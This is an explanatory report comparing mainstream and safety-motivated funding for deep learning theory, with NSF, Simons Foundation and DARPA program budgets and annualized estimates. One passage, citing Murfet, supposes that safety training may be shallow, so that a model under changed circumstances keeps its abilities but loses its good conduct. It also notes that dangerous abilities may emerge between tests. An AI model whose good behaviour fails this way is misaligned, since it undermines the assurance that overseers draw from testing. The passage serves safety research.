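# Mainstream and Safety-Motivated Funding for Deep Learning Theory: How the Two Compare in Scale

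## What is being compared

Deep learning is a way of building software by training neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are tuned by a computer until the function fits a collection of examples. Today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems use deep learning. Engineers found most of its techniques by trial and error, and there is no settled explanation of why they work so well. Deep learning theory is mathematical work aimed at explaining how neural networks train, generalize to new cases and represent what they learn.

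Two groups of funders pay for deep learning theory. Government science agencies, defense research offices and general science foundations fund it as they fund other basic science. Philanthropies, government institutes and AI companies fund it because they expect it to help make AI systems safe. The gap between the two groups' spending depends heavily on what one counts.

### What theorists want to explain

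Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a task with a score for errors (the loss), and a learning rule. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, η for the step size and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Anyone who runs this procedure can inspect all of it and record every number along the way. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is complexity, because so many parameters interact that nobody can tell from the equation what the finished network will do.

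One puzzle is why networks with more parameters than data can still work well on new examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a common test collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 27 for every photograph. A function that flexible ought to overfit, meaning that it should fit the quirks of its training examples and fail on new ones. Yet even without data augmentation and weight decay, two common guards against overfitting, the network labeled every training photograph and 85.75% of unseen ones correctly.

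Then they scrambled the labels, so that a cat might be labeled "truck", and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% on the training photographs but scored 9.78% on unseen ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

The scrambled run is a problem for classical statistical learning theory. The theory bounds the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error rates on its training sample and on fresh data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the bound depends on capacity, a measure of how flexibly a whole class of models can fit any sample. Low capacity guarantees a small gap for every model in the class, but a network that can fit random labels has such high capacity that the bound no longer guarantees a small gap. Capacity also depends on the network, not the labels, so it was the same in both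 of Zhang's runs, while the gap was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other.

Not everyone finds this mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that frameworks several decades old already cover it. His simplest example is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

R(h) is the expected error of the trained network h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on n training examples, and Δ is the range of the error measure. P(h) is a weight that the analyst gives to h independently of the training data. If P(h) is larger for networks that compress into smaller files, even a network with billions of parameters can have a useful guarantee, provided that it fits its data and compresses well.

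Sterkenburg and colleagues criticize appeals to simplicity more generally. They argue that in the newer accounts, "simplicity" means a property of one trained model, such as a short description, and that no theorem connects this property to good predictions. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, but it holds for any P, so it favors compressible networks because the analyst chose a P that favors them. It is still unexplained why gradient descent on real photographs should arrive at a compressible network. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists how networks learn internal representations among the things that do set them apart.

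Theorists also want to know why some abilities appear suddenly during training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the unseen ones barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At step 50,000, it would have seemed only to have memorized the training equations.

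Language models show abrupt changes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes induction heads, components that let a transformer continue a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B C A B, for example, the model looks back to the first A B and predicts C. In the models Olsson and colleagues examined, these components formed in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same window, but the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

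Some reported jumps come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for only some cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in the internals of networks during single training runs. In grokking, by contrast, the circuit that does the arithmetic grows gradually through the long plateau, and only the test score changes abruptly.

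It is uncertain how much of this carries over to commercial systems. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale language-model training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) takes a step in that direction by studying five grammatical phenomena in language models. It separates test examples whose critical phrases appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrases did not. Its models have 35 to 130 million parameters, whereas modern systems have hundreds of billions, according to Simon and colleagues.

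### Why a safety funder would pay for answers

Developers test models for dangerous abilities at intervals during training. Barez and colleagues argue that a clean result offers limited assurance about the finished model if an ability can arrive between tests, or between a small model and a slightly larger one. They say theory might contribute a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that changes before the behavior does. The evidence for such early warnings is still weak. In nearly every demonstration, researchers finished the training run, identified the mechanism to look for, and then traced it backward through saved copies of the network. Predicting a dangerous ability before it appears is harder, and Barez and colleagues call such forecasting underdeveloped.

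Generalization bears on safety just as directly. A company can train a model to behave well in situations it sets up, but it then releases the model into other situations. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit started by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, want principled reasons to believe that good behavior under test will persist in large, long-running tasks in the world. They do not expect a complete theory of deep learning, though they note that one would make certain alignment problems (problems of getting an AI system to pursue the intended aims) trivial.

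Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of those founders, gave a more specific version in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said that much safety training changes the data so that the network learns the desired behavior. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, appear in an enormous number of examples and may shape a network more deeply than anything safety training adds. When circumstances change, the shallower patterns could fail first, leaving a system that keeps its abilities but loses its good conduct. A theory that could measure how deep a pattern goes would help detect this. Murfet called this the optimistic story and said that the exact benefit for alignment was hard to specify. He had said no when a colleague first asked him whether his field could help with alignment.

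Simon and colleagues add the policy argument that governments will probably have to regulate AI in some form, and that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

### The two sides and the two scopes

Mainstream funding is money that government science agencies, defense research offices and general science foundations give without citing AI safety as the reason. Safety-motivated funding is money that a funder gives, or spends on its own staff, because it expects the research to help make AI systems safe. The classification depends on the funder's reason, not on the subject of the research or the researcher's motives.

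The subject of the research does not determine whether its funding counts as mainstream or safety-motivated. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy for mathematics and basic science, funds the Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, in which seventeen researchers led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford University aim to discover the principles by which large networks learn, compute and reason. The announcement presents this as basic science, so the money counts as mainstream. Resolution also lists learning theory among its areas of interest, but its spending counts as safety-motivated. Either funder could support work that produces the same theorem, and some researchers receive both kinds of money. An AI company's spending on theory purely to train its models more cheaply counts as neither.

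The comparison also depends on which research is counted on each side. The strict scope covers only deep learning theory. The broad scope covers the science of deep learning, meaning the theory plus experiments that test it, such as studies of training dynamics (how a network changes during training).

Typical strict-scope work starts from a simplified network whose layers only multiply the input by matrices. Under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting parameters, mathematicians can solve the training equations exactly, and the solution shows that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. The grokking experiments belong only to the broad scope, because Power and colleagues measured networks without deriving a theory. The paper by Zhang and colleagues is a borderline case because it mostly reports experiments but also proves that a two-layer network with 2n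 + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each.

Such cases are common because the field has shifted, as Simon and colleagues describe, from a largely mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort that makes predictions and checks them. Many current grants therefore fall only partly within the strict scope, and a figure for it involves more guesswork than one for the broad scope. Interpretability research, which examines the internals of trained networks, counts in the broad scope when it tests a general account of how networks learn or represent things, but not when it aims to monitor or edit one finished model.

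### How to read a grant figure

Funders report the size of a grant in several ways, and the figures for a single award can differ several-fold.

- The announced total is the sum in the press release, usually the most that the funder expects to pay over the whole award.
- The obligated amount is what a government agency has legally committed so far. An agency may commit a long award in yearly portions, so this figure can trail the announced total for years.
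- The paid amount is the money that has actually left the funder.
- Indirect costs are the host institution's overheads, such as buildings and administration. Some figures include them and others do not.
- The award length is the number of years that the money covers.

A fundraising goal is none of these. When Resolution's founders wrote that they aimed to raise $100–150 million initially, they were describing a hope.

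The Simons Foundation gives a collaboration of this kind up to $2 million a year for four years, including indirect costs, and may extend the funding for three more. The initial award is thus worth at most $8 million. An extension at the same rate, which the foundation does not promise, would bring the maximum to $14 million, so accurate reports of the same award can differ depending on whether they give the annual, initial or extended amount.

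Dividing by time removes most of the confusion. For an award with total T that covers L years, the annualized amount is

A = T / L

and one side's spending in a given year is the sum of A over all the awards running in that year. Where only part of an award pays for research within the scope, only that part of T enters the formula.

In a hypothetical case, a foundation announces $6 million for four years starting in 2024, and an agency announces $1 million for two years starting in 2026. Spread evenly, these grants provide $1.5 million and $0.5 million a year, so spending in 2026 is $2 million. Counting announcements instead would give $6 million for 2024 and $1 million for 2026, although research went on at a similar pace in both years. If the foundation's figure includes indirect costs at 50% of direct costs, the research receives $1 million of the $1.5 million each year. Comparing that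 $1 million with another funder's figure that includes indirect costs would understate the foundation's funding by a third.

The formula assumes even spending, but spending is seldom even, and new programs tend to hire slowly and spend late. This matters less for a comparison of scale than using the same kind of figure on both sides. The announced total, including indirect costs, is the figure private funders are most likely to publish.

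### The order of the estimate

Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side estimate of mainstream and safety-motivated funding for deep learning theory. Older tallies cover only safety spending. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, written when little information on 2018 was available, breaks that spending down by field of work. It describes the field in 2014 as split roughly evenly between strategic research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a technical program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that placed little emphasis on deep learning. If that is right, safety-motivated funding for deep learning theory was close to zero at the time.

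An estimate of current funding has to start from individual awards. The easiest to find come from labeled programs, whose descriptions name the theory or foundations of deep learning as their purpose. Mainstream funders also pay for theory through general research budgets, such as ordinary grants in statistics or computer science, and the share that goes to theory has to be inferred. The report then covers safety funders' spending, the number of researchers on each side, including the AI companies' own teams, and the computing power available to them. It corrects for double counting before calculating any ratio, because a dollar counted on both sides pulls the ratio toward one. The ratio varies with the definitions used, and its values bear on the value of the marginal dollar, the next one a safety funder spends.

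## Programs created to fund deep learning theory

The labeled programs of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Simons Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) total about $5 million to $14 million a year in 2026. The range is wide because it is unclear whether one large item, an NSF institute, belongs in the total. Including programs in Germany, Britain and Canada and grants from the European Research Council would raise both ends of the range.

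### The NSF–Simons collaborations of 2020

In January 2020, NSF and the Simons Foundation opened a one-time competition called Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning, or MoDL (NSF, 2020). NSF expected to have $10 million for two five-year projects, and the Simons Foundation would contribute up to another $10 million. Each project could spend up to $2 million a year from the two funders combined.

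Two university teams won. The University of California, Berkeley, leads the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning, and Johns Hopkins University leads THEORINET, whose full name is Transferable, Hierarchical, Expressive, Optimal, Robust, Interpretable NETworks. In its announcement NSF put the award at $10 million for each team over five years, which matches the call. The annualized amount is therefore

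T = $10 million (NSF) + $10 million (Simons) = $20 million

L = 5 years

A = $20 million / 5 = $4 million a year

Each collaboration receives $2 million of this annual total, and each funder provides $2 million. Counting only NSF's half would put the program at $10 million, or $2 million a year.

The $4 million is a maximum, because both the Simons contribution and the yearly project budgets were "up to" figures. NSF planned its share as continuing grants, so the amount obligated would have been less than the amount announced for most of the five years. Each team had to write half of its budget under NSF's rules and half under the Simons Foundation's, which has its own policy on indirect costs, so a single overhead percentage can't be used to calculate how much of the $2 million was available for research. The foundation also agreed to pay directly for the annual meetings in New York, probably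 in addition to the $20 million.

Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* describes a Berkeley agenda that fits the strict scope closely. Its hypotheses are that having more parameters than data makes optimization easier, that networks can fit their training data exactly and still generalize because training favors certain solutions, and that depth lets a network build complex representations out of simple ones. One of THEORINET's four lines of work, however, is designing new architectures rather than explaining existing networks. If the four cost the same and design did not count as theory, THEORINET's annual figure would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million. The table below keeps the full amount because the design work also rests on mathematics.

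Both five-year awards began in 2020 and end in 2025. Universities often get extra time to spend what is left of a grant, but the extension does not add money.

### The calls that followed

In 2021, NSF replaced the 2020 competition with a second one, *Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise in the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations* (SCALE MoDL), which it held without the Simons Foundation. NSF had found that many approaches in the first competition suited smaller teams better, so instead of two large awards it planned 15 to 20, each worth up to $1.2 million and lasting up to three years. It expected to spend $15 million in all, or an average of $750,000 to $1 million per award.

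Spread over three years, $15 million is $5 million a year. In 2023, when the MoDL collaborations were also running, announced funding for the two programs together came to $9 million a year, $7 million of it from NSF. Applications were due by May 12, 2021, so three-year awards would have ended in 2024 or 2025, depending on how quickly NSF made them.

NSF also published a letter, *Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning and Related Areas (MoDL+)*, encouraging teams to submit theory proposals to existing NSF programs with "MoDL:" in the title. The letter set no money aside, so it adds nothing to the labeled total, and any resulting grants belong with general research budgets. NSF has since archived the letter.

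The current successor is NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (MFAI, 2024), which lists MoDL and SCALE MoDL among earlier investments. The title no longer mentions deep learning, and the research goals extend to related subjects such as federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The program still counts as labeled because NSF requires a focus on mathematical and theoretical foundations, and its example questions include the dynamics of training very large models and double descent, in which a model's error on new data can fall, rise and fall again as the model grows.

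MFAI's budget is easy to misread. NSF expects to have up to $8.5 million a year for *new* awards, with as many as 15 awards in each annual round. An award is worth between $500,000 and $1.5 million and lasts 36 months. The $8.5 million is therefore what one round commits for three years, not what the program spends in one, and each round adds about $2.8 million to annual spending:

$8.5 million / 3 years ≈ $2.83 million a year

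If NSF made all 15 awards, the average would be about $567,000, close to the minimum.

Proposals for the first round were due in October 2024. One grant from that round supports *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*, a joint project in which the University of Wisconsin–Madison receives $200,000 for September 2025 to August 2028. NSF committed the full amount at the outset. The amount is below the program's $500,000 minimum because it is one university's part of a larger award. Grant records list these parts separately, so only their sum is comparable to the figures in the call.

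That grant began about eleven months after the deadline. If later rounds move at the same pace, second-round grants will start around September 2026 and third-round grants around September 2027. Funding for *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* would then run at $2.8 million a year until the second round begins, $5.7 million for the following year, and the full $8.5 million only from September 2027 to August 2028, when the first grants expire. The last deadline in the call is October 9, 2026, and the federal grants listing is due to be archived on November 8, 2026. Further labeled awards from this line of NSF programs will need a new call.

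Researchers whose main job is at a for-profit company cannot serve as senior personnel on an MFAI project, so the program does not fund AI companies' own theorists.

### The Simons Foundation on its own

The Simons Foundation did not take part in SCALE MoDL but later started the Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. The collaboration costs up to $2 million a year, as much as the foundation's maximum share of the 2020 awards, so the foundation's labeled spending is about level. Simons Foundation International provides the money, and the Simons Foundation administers the grants.

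The launch announcement has no start date. In it, the director, Surya Ganguli, says AI tools had advanced rapidly over the previous few years and entered daily life, which suggests a launch in 2023 or later. A four-year award that began then would still be running in 2026.

The table includes the full $2 million, although some of it probably falls outside the strict scope. The collaboration draws on theoretical neuroscience as well as physics and mathematics, and its goal of explaining reasoning and creativity in large networks will require experiments as well as proofs.

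### An institute the size of several programs

NSF also funds AI research through large institutes, each shared among many researchers. In both the SCALE MoDL and MFAI calls, the agency mentions an earlier institute competition, NSF 20-503, with a theme on the foundations of machine learning. An institute under that theme would count as a labeled program, although machine learning is broader than deep learning.

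A later NSF competition, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, suggests the general size of such awards. It offered $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or $4 million a year on average. One institute at that rate costs as much as both NSF–Simons collaborations combined. The competition was for a different set of institutes, so the figure is an estimate of what a foundations institute might cost, not a record of what NSF paid for one.

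The institute may also not be running in 2026, because a first five-year award from 2020 would have ended in 2025 and NSF may not have extended it. For both reasons, the $4 million counts only toward the high total.

### DARPA's contracts

DARPA, which funds research for the US military, runs AI Quantified, the main defense program created to fund deep learning theory. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the program aims to develop mathematical foundations that guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why a capability will or will not appear. DARPA argues that tests modeled on human exams cannot provide such guarantees, because merely rewording a question may change a system's answer.

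According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*, one part of the program develops rigorous foundations for understanding capabilities, and the other develops ways to evaluate AI models. The work runs in two 18-month phases. DARPA (2024) anticipated multiple awards in its call for proposals, and the amounts of two awards are public.

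Kitware, a software company, has a contract worth up to $3,715,656 over three years from May 2025, or about $1.24 million a year, according to HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*, an entry in a database of government contracts. The contract reimburses Kitware's costs and adds a fixed fee, so the sum is a ceiling that includes the company's profit. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* states that the company leads the program's testing and builds a toolkit for it. The contract falls within the broad scope because the work tests theory, but it falls outside the strict scope.

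The research institute SRI International received $1,768,725 on May 15, 2025, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The notice does not include the contract's length, but the award comes to $0.59 million a year if it covers both phases, or $1.18 million a year if it covers only the first. The notice also does not make clear whether SRI works on foundations or on evaluation.

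The two contracts together provide between $1.8 million and $2.4 million a year. The whole program costs more if DARPA made the other awards it anticipated. Since both contracts date from May 2025, the second phase should start around November 2026 and end around May 2028.

In 2026, DARPA opened a call, *MATHBAC*, for a mathematical account of how AI agents communicate and coordinate. The total for labeled programs excludes it, despite its mathematical focus, because it concerns the behavior of groups of AI systems rather than how a network trains or generalizes.

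### The table and the totals

Amounts in the table are announced maximums or expected sums, and a dash means no amount is available to count. MFAI has one row for each round so its spending is listed under the right years.

| Funder | Program | Announced total | Years | Annualized amount | Running in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Simons Foundation | Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning | $10 million | 2020–2025 | $2 million | No |
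| NSF and Simons Foundation | THEORINET | $10 million | 2020–2025 | $2 million | No |
| NSF | SCALE MoDL | $15 million | Up to three, from the 2021 call | $5 million | No |
| NSF | MoDL+ letter | – | – | – | No, archived |
| NSF | MFAI, first round | $8.5 million | 2025–2028 | $2.8 million | Yes |
| NSF | MFAI, second round | $8.5 million | Three, probably from late 2026 | $2.8 million | Probably, from late 2026 |
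| NSF | MFAI, third round | $8.5 million | Three, probably from 2027 | $2.8 million | No |
| NSF | Institute on the foundations of machine learning | – | – | – | Only if extended |
| Simons Foundation | Physics of Learning and Neural Computation | $8 million | Four, with a possible three more | $2 million | Yes, on the likely start date |
| DARPA | AI Quantified, SRI International | $1.8 million | From May 2025 | $0.6–1.2 million | Yes |
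| DARPA | AI Quantified, Kitware | $3.7 million | 2025–2028 | $1.2 million | Yes |
| German Research Foundation | Priority program on the theoretical foundations of deep learning | – | – | – | – |

The low total for 2026 contains only the programs that are clearly about theory and very probably running, which are the first round of MFAI and the Simons collaboration:

$2.83 million + $2.00 million ≈ $4.8 million a year

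The high total adds the second round of MFAI, both DARPA contracts (with SRI's at the higher rate) and one institute at NSF's average rate:

$5.67 million + $2.00 million + $1.18 million + $1.24 million + $4.00 million ≈ $14.1 million a year

The largest part of the gap is the institute's $4 million. The second MFAI round accounts for $2.8 million and DARPA for $2.4 million. The high total slightly overstates funding for calendar 2026 because it counts the second MFAI round at its full annual rate. If those grants begin in September, they will supply only about $0.9 million before the year ends.

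Both totals assume that the funders pay what they announced, so actual funding could fall below the low total. NSF made its MFAI budget conditional on available funds and good proposals, and a smaller first round would reduce the low total. It would also fall, to $3.4 million, if only half of the first round's money went to deep learning and the rest to other parts of AI.

Labeled funding has not clearly grown since 2023, when NSF and the Simons Foundation together had $9 million a year in the MoDL and SCALE MoDL awards. The equivalent figure for 2026, excluding the institute, is between $4.8 million and $7.7 million, and DARPA's two contracts raise the upper figure to $10.1 million. The Simons share held steady, but NSF's fell because SCALE MoDL's grants ended before enough MFAI rounds overlapped to replace them. NSF's labeled spending could pass its 2023 level of $7 million in late 2027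 if the first MFAI round is at full size and the other two together reach about three-quarters of their full size.

Some of this money could arguably count as safety-motivated. DARPA wants guarantees so that the military and society can deploy generative AI "safely and effectively", and NSF hopes that deeper mathematical understanding will help prevent AI's unintended consequences. The programs count as mainstream here because their stated reasons are dependable military systems and scientific progress, with safety as one benefit among several. Moving the two DARPA contracts to the safety side would leave the low total unchanged and reduce the high total to $11.7 million.

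### Labeled money outside the totals

Germany's priority program counts as labeled based on its title alone, so leaving its amount blank makes both totals too low. British and Canadian programs also fund deep learning theory. The European Research Council gives grants to individual researchers in every field, so its theory awards have to be identified one at a time. US defense research offices also support university teams working on learning theory, separately from DARPA's contracts.

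As a hypothetical example, if Germany, Britain, Canada, the European Research Council and the US defense offices each spent $2 million a year, the cost of one Simons collaboration, they would add $10 million to each total. The low total would triple to about $15 million, while the high one would rise by only about 70%, to about $24 million.

The funder's nationality also does not reliably show where the research happens. The Berkeley collaboration includes researchers at the Hebrew University in Israel and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, and THEORINET includes one at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. The Simons physics collaboration has members in Lausanne, Leipzig, Montreal and Taiwan. Adding the European and Canadian programs to the table would add separate funding, but some of their researchers would also be working on the programs already listed.

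## Theory paid for from general research budgets

Professors can prove theorems about neural networks without ever applying to a program with deep learning in its name, because an ordinary grant in statistics or computer science can pay for the work and the university pays their salaries whatever the subject. A count of labeled programs leaves out this money. Nobody appears to have measured what share of US federal spending on AI research goes to deep learning theory. If the share is 1%, general budgets supply roughly $21 million a year for the theory, and if it is anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, they supply between $9 million and $44 million.

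### Where the money comes from

Most of this funding probably comes from ordinary grants, for which researchers propose their own projects. According to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the agency planned about 5,800 research grants for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025. The average grant was $192,400 a year for three years. Young faculty can also apply to NSF's CAREER program, which covers every field the agency supports.

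Universities fund deep learning theory through salaries, and institutes through income from their endowments. Neither has a public tally by subject, so hypothetical figures can only suggest the scale. If 100 professors each cost $250,000 a year in salary and benefits and spend a fifth of their time on deep learning theory, their universities pay $5 million a year for it. An institute that draws 4.5% a year from a $100 million endowment and spends a fifth of its budget on theory adds $0.9 million.

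The estimates below leave out both. Universities are neither science agencies nor foundations, so their own money doesn't count as mainstream funding in this report, even though it pays for much of a theorist's time.

### Adding up individual awards

Analysts can find unlabeled money by searching grant records for a phrase such as "deep learning", or for the program codes a funder attaches to its awards. They read the results, discard the irrelevant ones, convert the rest to annual amounts and add them up.

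Jason Lee at the University of California, Berkeley, leads two NSF awards of this kind. *Towards a Theory of Deep Learning* is a CAREER award with an estimated total of $582,958. One part of the project compares neural networks with kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. The comparison may show that networks learn useful features of their data and that kernel methods cannot. *Toward a Mathematical Foundation of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, award 2539753, has an estimated total of $300,000. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards to make a sequence of decisions. Most existing theory of it covers only problems with a small number of possible situations, so it doesn't apply to the neural networks that engineers use.

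The CAREER award runs for 23 months from July 2025, and the reinforcement learning award for 15 months from the same date:

$582,958 / (23/12) ≈ $304,000 a year

$300,000 / (15/12) = $240,000 a year

Together they provide $544,000 a year. Using the amounts that NSF had obligated, $508,848 and $249,987, lowers the sum to about $465,000.

The dates cause a larger error. CAREER awards normally last five years, so a 23-month period suggests that NSF reissued an older award under a new number, as it does when a researcher moves to another university. If the $582,958 covers the full five years, it comes to $117,000 a year, and the two awards together provide $357,000 a year instead of $544,000.

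Choosing the search terms is also difficult. Both awards carry the code "Machine Learning Theory", but projects on methods unrelated to neural networks can carry it too. The CAREER award also has a code for automated chip design, which does not appear in its abstract. A search for "deep learning" will miss a statistician who writes only about "overparameterized models". The reinforcement learning award has "MoDL:" in its title, as NSF's letter to theorists had suggested. It belongs here, but an analyst who had already counted it as labeled would have to remove it.

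A full search of NSF's records would need many such judgments. Until one is done, NSF's average grant size gives a rough way to convert the number of awards to dollars. Fifty theory awards of average size would cost $9.6 million a year, 100 would cost $19.2 million, and 200 would cost $38.5 million. If NSF makes 5,800 new research grants a year and each lasts three years, about 17,400 would be running at once, and 100 theory awards would be one in 174 of them.

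### Taking a share of an official total

The other method, which is top-down, calculates theory funding as s × B, where B is an official total for AI research and s is the share that goes to deep learning theory.

The US government publishes a total for its AI research spending every year through NITRD, the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists two kinds of AI spending. Dedicated AI research came to an estimated $2,357 million in fiscal 2025. Cross-cutting research, which involves AI but has another main purpose, came to $1,834 million, more than half of it from the National Institutes of Health.

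Almost all theory funding falls under dedicated research. NITRD lists general machine learning work as an example of dedicated research but counts robotics and data management elsewhere. Theory would therefore be a smaller share of the wider total of $4,191 million.

A narrower base is also possible because NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* breaks down the agency's AI spending by directorate (a major division of the agency). The computer science directorate planned $342 million in fiscal 2024 and the mathematics and physics directorate $73 million, a total of $415 million. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with other topics and programs.

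| Assumed theory share | NSF's two directorates, $415 million | Dedicated federal AI, $2,357 million | Dedicated and cross-cutting AI, $4,191 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $4.2 million |
| 0.5% | $2.1 million | $11.8 million | $21.0 million |
| 1% | $4.2 million | $23.6 million | $41.9 million |
| 2% | $8.3 million | $47.1 million | $83.8 million |
| 5% | $20.8 million | $117.9 million | $209.6 million |

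Every result is proportional to theory's share, so doubling the share doubles the estimated funding. Comparing the columns rules out some values. If theory receives 2% of dedicated federal AI money and the two NSF directorates pay for all of it, theory takes up 11% of their AI budgets, which seems high because they also fund computer vision, language processing, chips and large institutes. At 1%, it would take up 5.7%, or less if defense offices pay part.

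The official total already includes the federal labeled programs, so the analyst has to subtract them to find the unlabeled part. Removing only the first round of MFAI, NSF's current program for the mathematics of AI, leaves

1% × $2,357 million − $2.8 million ≈ $20.7 million a year

The same subtraction gives $9.0 million at a share of 0.5% and $44.3 million at 2%. If every uncertain federal program in the high labeled total is running, the amount to subtract is $12.1 million, and the unlabeled part at 1% falls to $11.5 million. Total federal money for theory at 1% is $23.6 million whether or not those programs are running.

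If the share were 0.5%, the federal programs in the high labeled total would use up the whole $11.8 million and leave nothing for ordinary grants such as the two at Berkeley. So either the share is above 0.5%, or some of those programs are not running.

The 1% figure is an assumption, but a search of awards could test it. Paying out $20.7 million a year would take about 108 average-sized NSF grants, or fewer NSF grants if other agencies contribute. If a careful search found only 30 grants, 1% would be too high.

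The base can change by a quarter between editions. NITRD earlier reported $1,789 million in enacted funding for dedicated AI research in fiscal 2024, but the 2026 supplement gives $2,237 million, partly because it includes supplemental funds. With theory's share held at 1%, that revision alone would raise the theory estimate from $17.9 million to $22.4 million.

NITRD's $1,834 million for fiscal 2026 is the president's request. Congress then gave NSF more than twice what he had asked for, so the 2025 estimate is a better guide to 2026 than the request is.

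### Explaining AI and applying it

Public spending on applying AI to other sciences is growing quickly, and almost none of it belongs in the estimate. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is the clearest example. According to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, the 12 projects will share the $159 million over three years, and the program's first year totals $434 million across 297 grants. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will use AI to speed up calculations of how quarks and gluons behave. Another team will build an AI platform to control particle accelerators with up to a million adjustable settings.

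These projects use neural networks as tools. If they succeed, physicists will know more about protons or run better accelerators, but they may not learn more about why the networks work. The Simons Foundation's physics collaboration instead uses ideas from physics to study networks. A grant counts toward theory when its goal is to explain neural networks. Some projects will do both, for instance by proving when a network's predictions about an accelerator are reliable, and only the theoretical part of those should count.

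Leaving out these 12 projects matters because they cost $53 million a year, about two and a half times the $20.7 million estimate for unlabeled theory.

They can also distort the estimate indirectly by inflating the official total. If the $434 million entered the base and the share stayed at 1%, the formula would add $4.3 million of theory that nobody had funded. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the White House made this pledge while expecting overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. Including the $5 billion at the same share would add $50 million, so the share has to shrink as applied AI grows.

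NSF's own AI total has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it includes education, test beds and shared computing resources along with research. The computing belongs in a separate comparison.

### A steady budget and fewer grants

NSF received $8,826 million in fiscal 2025 and $8,750 million in fiscal 2026, a drop of less than 1%, although the president had requested $3,903 million for 2026. For 2027 he has asked for $3,963 million, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. The 2027 request includes $655 million for AI, 32% below the 2025 plan of $965 million, and would cut the computer science directorate by 63%.

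The number of new grants fell much more sharply. AIMBE (2026), a society for medical and biological engineering, reports 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, down 21%, citing NSF's financial report. The 2027 budget request gives a lower figure for that year, 7,400 competitive awards, probably because it counts fewer kinds of award.

Fiscal 2026 was worse, with about 6,100 new grants expected, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by *Nature*. The article attributes the drop mainly to $1 billion that NSF moved to a central account, where its core grant programs could not use it. An anonymous employee said most of that money would go to a program on major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI.

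NSF used to pay out many multiyear grants in yearly portions. It now pays for most new grants in full at the start and has been paying off the balance of older ones. More of each year's budget therefore goes to research in later years, and the same total funds fewer new grants.

By September 21, with nine days left in the fiscal year, NSF was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). NSF may still be able to spend the money, since its research account stays available for two years, but a year earlier it had carried over only about $31 million of that account.

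Some theorists were more exposed to the fall in NSF awards than others. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (American Institute of Physics), reports that physics grants fell less than grants in other fields of the mathematics and physics directorate. AI is an official priority, which may have protected grants with AI in the title better than grants in statistics or pure mathematics.

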